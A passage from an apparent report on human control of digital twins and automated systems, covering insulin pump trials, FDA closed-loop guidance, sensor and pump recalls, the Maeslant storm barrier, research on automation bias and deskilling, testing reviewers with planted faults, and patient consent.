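| Pump alone | 2 weeks | Their own automated system |
| Pump with information | 4 weeks | The same, plus graphs and statistics about their glucose |
| Pump with twin | 16 weeks | The same, plus suggested settings every two weeks and the what-if simulator |

One group started with the pump alone and finished with the twin, and the other did the reverse, so each person served as their own comparison. Information alone had no additional effect, so better graphs are unlikely to explain the improvement. But the twin period combined the software's suggestions with the simulator, and the trial cannot show which of them helped. If the suggestions produced all of the improvement, the wearers' experiments were unnecessary, and a system that updated its own settings might have done equally well.

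The researchers and others have still drawn conclusions about the part people played. In the UVA Center's account, Kovatchev describes the trial as a test of "human–machine co-regulation", in which person and algorithm adapt to each other. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a 2026 review of the psychological side of diabetes technology, credits the improvement to adjustments that participants made after trying scenarios on their twins. That may be right, but showing it would take a trial in which some participants received only the suggestions and others also received the simulator.

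People who started with the twin could also carry their new settings and habits into the later periods, which would make the twin's benefit look smaller than it was. The pump-alone period was much shorter than the twin period, and everyone knew which one they were in. The trial excluded people who had recently had a severe episode of low glucose with a seizure or loss of consciousness, so it provides little evidence about those most at risk. The university owns the patent on the web tool and told participants that it might make money if the results were good.

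### Limits, alarms and fallback

The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives non-binding guidance on the safety of devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, without a person approving the change. These include insulin systems and some ventilators and anaesthesia machines. One benefit the FDA lists is that such devices can treat patients when time constraints make manual control unsuitable.

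It recommends operating limits on how much the device delivers at any moment, how much it delivers in total, and how fast the amount changes. The total should include anything the device has delivered that the body has not yet responded to. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters a great deal for insulin.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 40, and the algorithm aims for 110. Her real level is 120, but a faulty sensor reads 200. The algorithm calculates that she needs (200 − 110) / 40 = 2.25 units. If nothing else changed, that dose would bring her real level down to 30, low enough that she could lose consciousness. If the pump allows only one unit to be active at a time, her level falls to 80 instead.

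But the sensor still reads 80 too high. After perhaps four hours, when the first unit has worn off, it shows 160 and the algorithm gives another unit, which lowers her real level to 40. The limit reduced the harm from the first dose and gave someone about four hours to find the fault, but it did not detect the error.

Alarms are supposed to bring that person in. The FDA wants devices to warn the user when they approach a limit or have been delivering the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the goal. It also warns that a closed loop can keep a measurement so steady that it hides a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally and a machine keeps raising the dose of a drug to hold up their blood pressure, the pressure alarm stays silent. The FDA therefore recommends showing staff both the result and how much the device is delivering, with an alarm for the amount delivered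 if necessary.

The last safeguard is a fallback for when the device detects a fault. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device might switch to a fixed dose set in advance and tell the user why. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, what training that takes, and whether the device lets the user take over without obstruction.

### When the reading is wrong or missing

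Recall notices show the kinds of faults these recommendations must address. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported a recall of some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors because they could read too high. Falsely high readings are more immediately dangerous than falsely low ones, because a person or pump acting on them may give too much insulin. Two injuries were reported.

In a larger problem the following year, sensors read too low rather than too high. Abbott (2025) announced that it had found the fault in internal tests and traced it to one production line. About three million sensors in the United States came from that line. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026. Such reports do not prove that the sensor caused each injury.

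The FDA describes harm that results from people's own decisions. Someone who sees a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or delay or skip an insulin dose. An automated pump that received the same reading would also hold back insulin. The notice does not say how many of the injured people used a pump, so the figures can't show whether people or pumps responded better to false readings. They do show that a person who relies on the same wrong number is weak protection. Symptoms and a separate blood glucose meter are both independent of the sensor, and Abbott and the FDA advised patients to use the meter when the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms.

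Missing data can be as troublesome as wrong data. According to the FDA, Tandem contacted customers in February 2025 about a software defect in its pumps. If the sensor lost its connection while glucose was high, the pump could misjudge the glucose trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) reports that software in 1,080 Beta Bionics pumps could receive delayed readings from one type of sensor and switch to a fallback mode. In this mode, the pump delivers only background insulin and the meal doses the wearer requests. It no longer corrects high glucose or suspends insulin when glucose is low, unless the wearer enters a reading from a blood glucose meter.

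That fallback is reasonable when the wearer is awake and knows about it, but during sleep it removes the protection against low glucose that makes the automation most valuable at night. The alarm can also fail. Cardiovascular Business' *Dexcom issues new recall for CGM apps due to safety risk* reports that a design error in the apps for some sensors made users miss the "Sensor Failed" alert, though nobody had linked an injury to it.

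The clearest example of a fallback that depended on a person is in Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which reports an FDA notice from November 2026. Some Tandem Mobi pumps gave false alarms about a blocked tube, then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries associated with the problem and no deaths.

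Stopping a pump that might be giving too much insulin is safe only for a while. Pumps normally contain only fast-acting insulin, so a wearer who sleeps through the alarm has little left in her body by morning. Her glucose rises and acids can build up in her blood, which may become life-threatening. Neither leaving the pump on nor turning it off is safe for as long as it takes someone to wake up, whereas the school's boiler can stay off for most of a night without harming anyone.

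### Advice that can wait for a nurse

Some diabetes twins can act slowly enough for a person to approve each decision. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (Wang, Faruqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin that wrote one text message a day for people with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and often makes too little. A neural network predicted the next day's glucose and weight from a participant's food, steps, weight and glucose. A search program then looked for food and activity targets that would improve the predicted values, and a nurse or trained colleague reviewed every recommendation before it went out. The reviewer gave each one a penalty from 1 (highly appropriate) to 1,000 (clinically inappropriate), which steered the program away from bad advice.

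Having a person review the recommendations took little work here. Ten people received the messages, so there were ten recommendations a day to review, compared with 2,880 readings a day from ten insulin pumps. A lunch suggestion can arrive a few hours late without harm, and the recipient can ignore it. The glucose predictions were also better suited to advice than to dosing, because 12% to 20% of them fell outside the zone that clinicians regard as accurate.

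The results provide little evidence of whether the twin worked. Over three months, the ten people who received messages lost an average of 5.87 pounds (2.7 kg), and the nine who received none lost 3.57 pounds (1.6 kg). Glucose did not change significantly in either group. Wang and colleagues call the difference in weight loss significant in the abstract, but the p-values in the results appear to be for the change within each group, which can be significant even if the groups don't differ significantly from each other. They also say that they can't separate the effect of personal advice from that of any daily reminder. They fitted the network to groups of patients with the same diet and conditions, so it was not really a twin of any one patient.

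### A barrier that closes on a forecast

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and the land around it from the North Sea. Its two curved floating gates, each about 210 metres long, normally rest in docks on either side of the shipping channel. When a storm surge approaches, water fills the docks, and the gates float out to meet in the middle and sink to the channel bed. A computer system predicts the water level from measurements and forecasts of the weather and tide. It starts closing the gates if the predicted level at Rotterdam is more than 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. People usually call this a forecast-driven control system, but it has much in common with a digital twin because it combines a model of a particular waterway with current data and has the power to act.

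People may drown if the barrier stays open in a major surge, but closing it unnecessarily blocks one of the world's busiest ports for hours. The barrier also can't stay closed indefinitely, because river water builds up behind it.

When the barrier opened in 1997, the target was for it to fail to close no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The designers did not believe human operators could decide reliably enough to meet that target. An operator would face the decision perhaps once in ten years, probably at night in a storm, knowing that a false alarm would be expensive.

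Staff can make the barrier less reliable if they must approve each closure, but more reliable if they step in only when the computer fails to start one. Suppose the operator fails to approve a necessary closure in time once in 100 storms. Even with perfect gates, the barrier would then fail ten times as often as the target allowed. Now suppose the computer starts closures itself but fails to do so once in 1,000 times, and staff start the closure themselves in nine of every ten such cases. The barrier would then stay open for that reason only once in 10,000 times.

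The second calculation assumes that the staff can notice what the computer missed. If the weather forecast is too low, they may also expect a harmless tide. They can spot a power failure or a crashed program much more easily.

The barrier's record shows the risk of trusting a machine's predicted reliability. A reassessment in the mid-2000s put the chance of a failed closure at around one in ten, far worse than the original target. After improvements to the equipment and maintenance, the Dutch authorities worked to a requirement of one in 100. These figures cover the whole barrier, including its gates and power supply, so they do not show that a person would have decided better than the computer. But a designer who leaves people out of the decision because the machine is more reliable has to keep checking the machine's reliability.

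People choose the barrier's closing level, maintain the gates, and carry out a test closure every year before the storm season. During a storm, staff are on site to watch, make repairs and operate the barrier manually if the automatic system fails. In 2007 the authorities temporarily lowered the closing level to 2.6 metres to test the barrier in a real storm, and that November it closed in one for the first time. It closed again in January 2018. In December 2023, during Storm Pia, the forecast passed the normal closing level of 3 metres and triggered a closure for the first time.

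All three closures held back the water, but three are too few to show how reliable the barrier is. A barrier that failed one time in ten would still have a 73% chance of working three times in a row. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on tests, inspections and calculations for the separate parts.

### Where human control goes

In both systems, people have little say over a single ordinary action but a great deal over what surrounds it:

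| Kind of control | Automated insulin delivery | Maeslant barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The wearer and her doctor adjust doses and targets over days or weeks | The authorities choose the water level for closing |
| Operating limits | The manufacturer and doctor cap doses and active insulin | Engineers set rules for reopening before the river rises too far |
| Maintenance | The wearer replaces sensors and tubing and installs updates | Staff inspect and repair the gates and hold a yearly test closure |
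| Fallback | The wearer checks with a meter and doses by hand | Staff on site take over the controls |

These forms of control involve different people with different amounts of time. A pump engineer can spend months choosing a limit that the algorithm applies in seconds. The wearer's role also changes during the day. She is on the loop when she is awake and looking at her glucose, out of the loop while she sleeps, and back on it if an alarm wakes her in time.

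The principle that human control should grow with the stakes can fit both systems if control includes this work. A pump that can kill its wearer should have stricter limits, better sensors and a more carefully designed fallback than a twin that texts her about lunch, but that doesn't mean she should approve more of its doses.

### Is this control too late?

A doctor who chooses a limit in March can't know that the wearer will have a stomach infection and a faulty sensor on the same night in November. Fixing the system after an accident doesn't help the person already injured. And if the fallback relies on alerting a person in an emergency, the decision may fall to someone who has been asleep for hours and hasn't calculated a dose by hand for years. The FDA warns of this loss of skill and awareness. On this view, relying on settings and limits leaves nobody in control during an emergency.

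Approval would often come too late as well, because the sleeping wearer can't approve a dose any faster than she can respond to an alarm. Requiring it would also deprive her of the adjustments that protect her on ordinary nights. A limit applies to every dose without her having to respond, and engineers can test it against thousands of bad nights before anyone wears the pump.

This reply works only if the limits and the fallback keep her safe until someone can take over. Designers can compare how long the fallback stays safe with how long a competent person takes to notice, understand and act. In the Mobi pumps, a false alarm started a fallback that was safe for only a few hours and that only the user could end. If a person could take longer to respond than the fallback stays safe, the pump needs something more, such as an alarm on a relative's phone or a more reliable way to detect a blockage.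 An "approve" button would not shorten the response time.

Practice can shorten it. The barrier's staff rehearse a closure every year, although they may go a decade without needing one. With her doctor's agreement, a pump user could also dose by hand for a day occasionally, so she still knows how to do it when the automation stops.

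## Testing whether the human control works

An organisation can give a person every opportunity to intervene and still not know whether that person stops any errors. In the drug factory example, review saved more than it cost for batches worth more than about £24,800, assuming the engineer catches 60% of the twin's wrong adjustments. If she caught only 5%, review would save more than it cost only for batches worth more than £298,000.

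### Why a person may add nothing

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates digital twins and is about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The rest usually includes noticing that the automation has gone wrong and taking over from it, and automation makes people worse at both.

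An experienced operator can bring a tank to a new temperature with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. After years of only watching a twin, an operator may be a beginner again. She will also have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. And she needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

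An accident in 2009 shows how dangerous a sudden handover can be. The speed sensors of an Air France airliner iced over above the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking control of it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken.

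If the factory bought the twin because it chooses temperatures better than the engineers do, an engineer has no obvious basis for rejecting one of its choices. Bainbridge called checking such decisions an impossible task, and thought that a person could at most judge whether they were broadly acceptable.

A reviewer who has kept all her skills can still make mistakes because of automation bias. She may approve a wrong adjustment although the evidence against it is on her desk, or ignore a strange smell from the tank because the twin has raised no alarm. More training in how to run the tank would not help, because she already knows how and her mistake was failing to check.

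### What the experiments found

A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the computer did more of one stage of a task or took over a later stage, such as choosing the action as well as analysing the information. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if a quantity always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

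| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. The loss seemed steepest when the computer went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that compared automation on either side of that change, the tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Most participants were students, and none had experienced automation failures in training. The analysis also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their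 size. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying such findings to complex workplaces extend to these experiments.

This evidence applies to the factory by analogy. It favours using the twin to forecast and leaving the choice to the engineer, at least where she might have to run the tank without the twin.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are old by current standards. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, like an engineer with an "approve" button. The effect sizes below are given as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

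| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with another team's experiments, which used the same method on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so people's corrections introduced more errors than they fixed. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

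If that applies to twins, an engineer who is less accurate than the twin and has no extra information will probably make its decisions worse on average. But that average counts all errors equally. If she wrongly blocks ten adjustments at £2,000 each and stops one that would have ruined a £500,000 batch, she has made the system less accurate but saved the factory £480,000. The results also varied a great deal between experiments, and the factory can't tell from them how its own engineers would do.

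More recent evidence suggests that working with AI can affect how people perform without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was switched on. The researchers compared similar examinations done without the software in the roughly three months before and after its introduction.

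The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

The study cannot show that the software caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. With more patients, doctors may have had less time for each, but the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The biggest drops were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, so part of the drop could be chance highs returning to normal.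 The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off, which would mean that their effort declined more than their ability.

All of these results come from other kinds of automation, and there is less evidence about digital twins themselves. *Trust me, I’m a twin?* (2025), a briefing from the Centre for People-Led Digitalisation in Bath, covers car, aircraft and marine engineering. Participants reported high trust in twins, even for uses that are not yet feasible. This shows a willingness to trust too much, but a survey of attitudes can't show whether the same people would approve a wrong adjustment. Lam and colleagues say that cognitive overload, poor training and unclear interfaces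 make operators' mistakes more likely, but they give no figures.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee the algorithms public bodies use. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. A rule that requires oversight can then be worse than no rule, because it makes a poor system look acceptable. The agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the last word, and when something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of whoever chose the system.

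A hospital could use an engineer in the same way. Suppose managers worry that the ventilation twin is unreliable but install it anyway because an engineer will approve every change. If she sees only the twin's own readings, her role has made an unsafe purchase possible. Without her, the managers might have bought a second sensor or kept the old controls.

One reply is that people can design oversight well and test it. Green partly agrees. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works, and he wants the public to be able to review both before the system is used. The disagreement is mainly about untested oversight, which supporters of oversight rules tend to consider better than none. Green thinks it may let through a system that should have been stopped.

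His worry applies to twins wherever an approval replaces a better safeguard. But reviewers' decisions are easier to check for twins of physical things than for many of the systems he examined. A factory can find out how often its reviewers are wrong, because it is much easier to settle whether a tank at 39°C kills the bacteria than whether an official was right to refuse someone a benefit, which people can dispute indefinitely.

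Researchers who study control rooms often recommend that automation filter the data and handle routine work while people keep the critical decisions. This is a reasonable starting design, but it needs testing.

### Five conditions for working control

A reviewer can stop a wrong action only if she has information that does not come from the twin, enough time to use it, the competence to interpret it, the authority to refuse the action, and a workable alternative. For example, an engineer who has her own excellent thermometer but no authority to refuse will notice errors without being able to prevent them.

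Each gap leaves traces that a manager can look for before running any test:

| Condition | What it means in the factory | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | A hand-held thermometer or a laboratory sample | Engineers approve adjustments without looking at anything but the twin's screen |
| Enough time | Time to read the proposal, check the tank and think | Typical approvals take three seconds, or veto periods often run out with no response |
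| Competence | Recent experience of running a tank | With the twin's proposal covered up, engineers cannot say what temperature they would choose |
| Authority to refuse | A refusal takes effect and costs the engineer nothing | Refusals need a manager's signature or count against output targets |
| A usable alternative | A safe standard temperature, or manual control | Engineers object to an adjustment and then approve it, because otherwise the batch would stop |

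Different people have to fix these problems. A designer can add a thermometer, but only management can stop penalising refusals. Sending reviewers on a course is often the wrong response to a missed error because it improves their competence, which may not have been the problem.

Bainbridge noted that operators used to computer displays may be lost if those displays disappear in an emergency, so she recommended wiring the main process readings directly to their instruments. In the factory, a dial connected straight to the tank would also supply independent information.

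### Planting faults in a copy of the twin

Even if all five conditions seem to hold, the catch rate is still unknown. The factory can measure it by giving its engineers known mistakes and counting how many they stop. The following procedure is one way to do this, for a site with 20 tanks and one adjustment per tank per day:

1. *Choose the faults.* Experts pick 30 wrong adjustments of the kinds that the twin might really make, and agree on why each is wrong.
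2. *Add sound cases.* They pick 200 correct adjustments from finished batches whose results are known.
3. *Run them on a copy.* The copy of the twin has no connection to the tanks, so approving a planted fault does nothing.
4. *Mix them with live work.* Over 60 days, about four test cases a day appear in the engineers' normal queue, unmarked. The engineers know that tests take place but not when.
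5. *Supply the outside evidence.* If an engineer asks for a hand reading, the tester gives the value that belongs to the test case. The real tank would show something unrelated, and the test would penalise her for checking.
6. *Count.* The tester records how many faults the engineers stop and how many sound adjustments they refuse, along with how long they take and what they do after refusing.
7. *Tell them.* The engineers learn which cases were planted, and why, soon after the test ends.

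The tester should pause the test whenever a real alarm sounds. If the engineer is on the loop, with no approvals to give, the tester instead measures whether the engineer notices the fault and reaches the stop button before the batch would have been lost.

Suppose the engineers stop 18 of the 30 faults, which is 60%. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be quite different. A standard formula, Wilson's interval, gives the plausible range:

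(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 of 30, the interval is about 42% to 75%. Under the factory's review rule, the batch value above which review is worth its cost is then somewhere between about £20,000 and £35,000. That is precise enough to decide whether to review a £500,000 batch, but not a £25,000 one. With 120 faults and the same 60%, the interval would shrink to about 51% to 68%, so halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many faults.

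If the engineers also refuse 10 of the 200 sound adjustments, the rate of wrong refusals is 5%, with a range of about 3% to 9%. Without this count, someone who refused every adjustment would get a perfect score.

The total can hide the most useful result. Suppose the 30 faults were of three kinds:

| Planted fault | Caught | What the engineer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed temperature is far outside the usual range | 9 of 10 | The number itself looks odd |
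| A sensor has failed and shows a constant value | 7 of 10 | A flat line on the screen |
| The model has drifted, but its forecasts match its data | 2 of 10 | Only a laboratory sample would reveal it |

Catching 2 of 10 drift faults is consistent with a true catch rate of about 6% to 51%, so the engineers catch around half of them at best. The twin cannot detect these faults, so reading the screen more carefully would make little difference, but regular laboratory samples might help.

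The factory should run the same faults through its automatic checks. If the checks stop 15 of the 30, including 12 of the 18 that the engineers caught, then the engineers caught only 6 of the 15 that the checks missed. The factory should therefore use a catch rate of 40%, rather than 60%, to decide whether the engineers' review is still worthwhile.

The test probably overstates how well the engineers catch faults in normal work. If the live twin is wrong once in 100 adjustments, the planted faults raise the share of wrong cases in the queue to about 3%, and people tend to look harder when errors are more common. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Faults in a copy do not make the real twin less reliable, but the engineers can't tell planted faults from real ones at the time, so it makes sense to keep planted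 faults rare and reveal them afterwards. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. If one engineer catches nearly everything and another nearly nothing, the range understates the uncertainty about the team.

The factory can plant only faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, and concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. The factory can learn a little about unforeseen faults by having a second engineer use laboratory results to re-examine a random sample of the adjustments the first approved.

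### Why few overrides prove little

Managers may be tempted to skip the test and look at how often engineers override the twin. In the notation of the review rule, the expected override rate is

p·c + (1 − p)·f

which adds the wrong adjustments that the reviewer catches to the right ones that she blocks. Take two factories in which nobody wrongly blocks anything. In one, the twin is wrong once in 1,000 adjustments and the engineer catches every error. In the other, it is wrong ten times in 1,000 and she catches one in ten. Both record one override per 1,000 adjustments, but in the second factory nine wrong adjustments get through.

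A rate near zero may therefore mean that the twin is excellent, that the reviewer approves everything, or that she sees the errors but does not dare to refuse. Only the catch rate can distinguish the first explanation from the other two, and telling those two apart requires the signs in the table of conditions.

A high rate is also hard to interpret. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators may have done this without finding anything wrong with the automation. She used the case to show how much people value their skills and how boring it is to be responsible for a machine they only watch.

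### Remedies and the evidence for them

Explanations are a popular remedy. *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022) presents a design for a digital twin of a warehouse with mobile robots. The twin would explain three kinds of decision to its operators: what data to collect, how to update the model, and how to change the robots' behaviour. Some of its choices may look wrong because they give up something now for a larger gain later, and without an explanation an operator can't tell these from mistakes. If she can trace a decision back to its data, she may also find that a faulty sensor caused it.

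Zhang and colleagues illustrated their design with the warehouse but did not test it on operators. They also point out that people need time to read explanations and get annoyed if they have to confirm trivial decisions. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. That average does not rule out a benefit from explanations that people can check. For example, an engineer can check "Cool the tank, because thermometer 2 reads 38°C" by looking at the thermometer, but "Cool the tank, because this maximises the yield" gives her nothing to check.

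*Trust me, I'm a twin?* makes the related recommendation that users be told what a twin can do and how its developers built and validated it. An engineer who knows that the twin has never had data from a hot summer has a reason to doubt its predictions in a heatwave. The briefing offers this as advice, not as a tested way to reduce overtrust.

Rotation means moving people between watching and other work. The half-hour limit on vigilance is a reason to do this, but rotation conflicts with Bainbridge's observation that operators need up to half an hour to get a feel for the process. If the factory changed the person at the screen every 30 minutes, each would leave just as she began to understand what the tanks were doing. It may be better to use alarms for the monitoring and have the same engineer alternate between sampling, maintenance and review of the same tanks, so that she stays informed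 through her other tasks. There is no evidence from digital twins for either version.

The strongest argument is for practice without the twin. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that is unrealistic, time on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. She noted that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

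The Polish study suggests that practice may not be enough. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, 648 against 734 with it. That is far more practice than one manual period per shift, but their detection rate on those examinations was still lower than before. If the software caused the drop by making the doctors less attentive, more of the same practice would not fix it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they rely on a machine. In the factory, the twin could withhold its proposal until the engineer enters the temperature she would choose.

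Another option is to divide the work instead of having a person check all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a decision that it clearly does better than a person. Only three of the experiments they found assigned separate parts in advance. The average effect was +0.22, but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could easily be harmful.

Since the evidence for every remedy is weak or indirect, the factory has to measure the effect on its own staff. It could introduce the laboratory sample for half of its tanks, plant 30 new drift faults in test cases for each half, and compare how many the engineers stop. If the engineers with samples stop 20 and the others stop 6, the sample is worth keeping. If both groups stop 6, their approval offers little protection against drift, and the factory needs a different check.

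## Decisions that belong to a person even when the twin is accurate

Reviewing a twin's actions becomes less worthwhile as the twin gets more accurate. If the drug factory's twin were wrong once in 10,000 adjustments instead of once in 100, review would pay for itself only on batches worth more than about £2.5 million. If the twin never made a mistake, there would be no errors for a reviewer to catch.

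Some decisions need a person even when the twin makes no mistakes. The person a decision affects may have to consent to it, she has a right to set her own aims, and someone has to be accountable for what the twin does. These reasons matter most for twins of patients, because patients have aims of their own, unlike bacteria in a tank.

### What people want from a medical twin

Sonego and Stead (2025), in *Decider, overruler, or trusted companion?*, explored how digital twins of people might change medical decisions. They interviewed three specialists in digital cardiology and one general practitioner, and held two 90-minute workshops with six non-specialists, who voted on 11 statements at the end.

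All six participants wanted full control over their health data and wanted decisions tailored to it. None agreed that they would trust computer models to make medical recommendations for them. Four were neutral and wanted a second opinion, and two said "not yet". Two wanted a digital twin of themselves, on conditions, and the other four voted neutral because they feared that someone might use it against them. Sonego and Stead conclude that a twin should support patients and clinicians without overriding their decisions.

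The six people had all studied on the same university course, so we can't generalize from them to patients. Their doubts about recommendations were mostly about accuracy, and better technology could remove those. But they also wanted tools that guide them and leave the choice to them, and they would still want that with a perfect twin.

One of the specialists said that accurate twins would make it harder for people to avoid arguing about what they value. Suppose a twin predicts that a new heart valve will give an 80-year-old three more years of life at a cost of €150,000. Society then has to decide whether to pay for the valve or, for example, for children's mental health care, and people can't avoid that question by disputing the forecast, as they could if it were vague.

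Research on healthcare twins has paid more attention to patients' data than to their autonomy. In *Realising the digital twin*, Burr, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed 29 papers on the ethical, legal and social issues of these twins. They identified 34 themes and ranked 11 as major, including privacy, bias and data quality. Patients' autonomy and legal liability were minor themes, although they still call liability a fundamental gap. Their sample leaned towards technical papers, but a broader review, *A survey on ethical digital twins in healthcare* (Maung, Richard and Pan, 2026), found a similar pattern. Of its 75 studies, 70 discussed privacy and security, 34 discussed accountability and 25 discussed autonomy.

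Burr and colleagues open with the case of a 42-year-old woman with early breast cancer. She can have chemotherapy, which has a higher success rate but severe side effects, or a targeted drug, which has fewer side effects but a less certain result. A twin of her tumour could one day simulate both treatments and help predict which "offers the best outcome", but someone first has to say what "best" means for her.

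### Four years or three

A hypothetical patient has a digital twin that is always right. With a strong cancer drug, she will live four years, but nerve damage will leave her hands numb. With a milder drug, she will live three years and her hands will work normally.

Let w be the value to her of a year with numb hands, where a year with working hands is worth 1. The strong drug is better for her if 4w > 3, or w > 0.75. A violinist might put w at 0.6, which makes the four years worth 2.4 good ones, so she would choose the milder drug. Someone who mostly wants to watch her grandchildren grow up might put w at 0.9, which makes them worth 3.6, so she would choose the strong drug. The two women could have identical bodies and identical digital twins and both be choosing sensibly, because w depends on what each of them values, which no further data about tumours or nerves would reveal.

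A hospital could take an average value of w from a public survey. Health services use such averages to set budgets, but a doctor can't learn from an average what this violinist wants. Her aim may not fit the formula. If her daughter is getting married in three and a half years, the violinist may accept numb hands to be at the wedding.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper about patients who can no longer decide for themselves, points out that often no option is medically superior, so the right treatment depends on how the patient would weigh the outcomes.

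Safeguards against error can miss these choices. Mazuz and Biswas (2026), in *Towards the future of personalized medicine*, place twins on a scale from human-led to twin-led decisions. They would let a twin act alone only when the risk is low and certainty is high, and would give a human a veto when the predicted harm passes a threshold. But the forecast from the violinist's twin is completely certain, and she is the one who has to decide whether numb hands are a greater harm than a lost year. Mazuz and Biswas still keep cancer treatment under clinicians' control, partly because patients prefer a doctor's authority. A more direct rule would be to ask the patient whenever well-informed people with the same forecast choose differently.

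### Why predicted consent is not consent

The twin might learn to estimate w from a patient's past choices. Even if it can predict with 99% accuracy that the violinist will choose the milder drug, her doctor should still ask her. A man who knows exactly how his neighbour will vote may not fill in her ballot, because a vote is her own act, even when others can predict it. The violinist's consent is also an act, and it gives the doctor permission to do something to her body that would otherwise be an assault. Asking her also gives her a chance to reconsider.

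A person can consent to a twin's actions without approving each one. Someone with an insulin pump, for example, agrees to the arrangement as a whole and helps choose its glucose target. If she lives alone, she might prefer a slightly higher target because nobody would find her if she passed out. The pump's adjustments then serve an aim she chose, even while she sleeps, so the twin can act alone without overriding her right to set her aims.

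Patients can feel pressure to consent even when the twin is accurate. The French Digital Health Delegation's *Digital Twins in Health* (2025) warns that consent could become "default adherence", with patients going along with a model because they feel unable to challenge it. The better the twin's forecasting record, the more foolish a patient may feel disagreeing with it, even if she disagrees about the aims of treatment, which that record doesn't cover. A doctor could reduce this pressure by asking what matters to her before showing her any recommendation.

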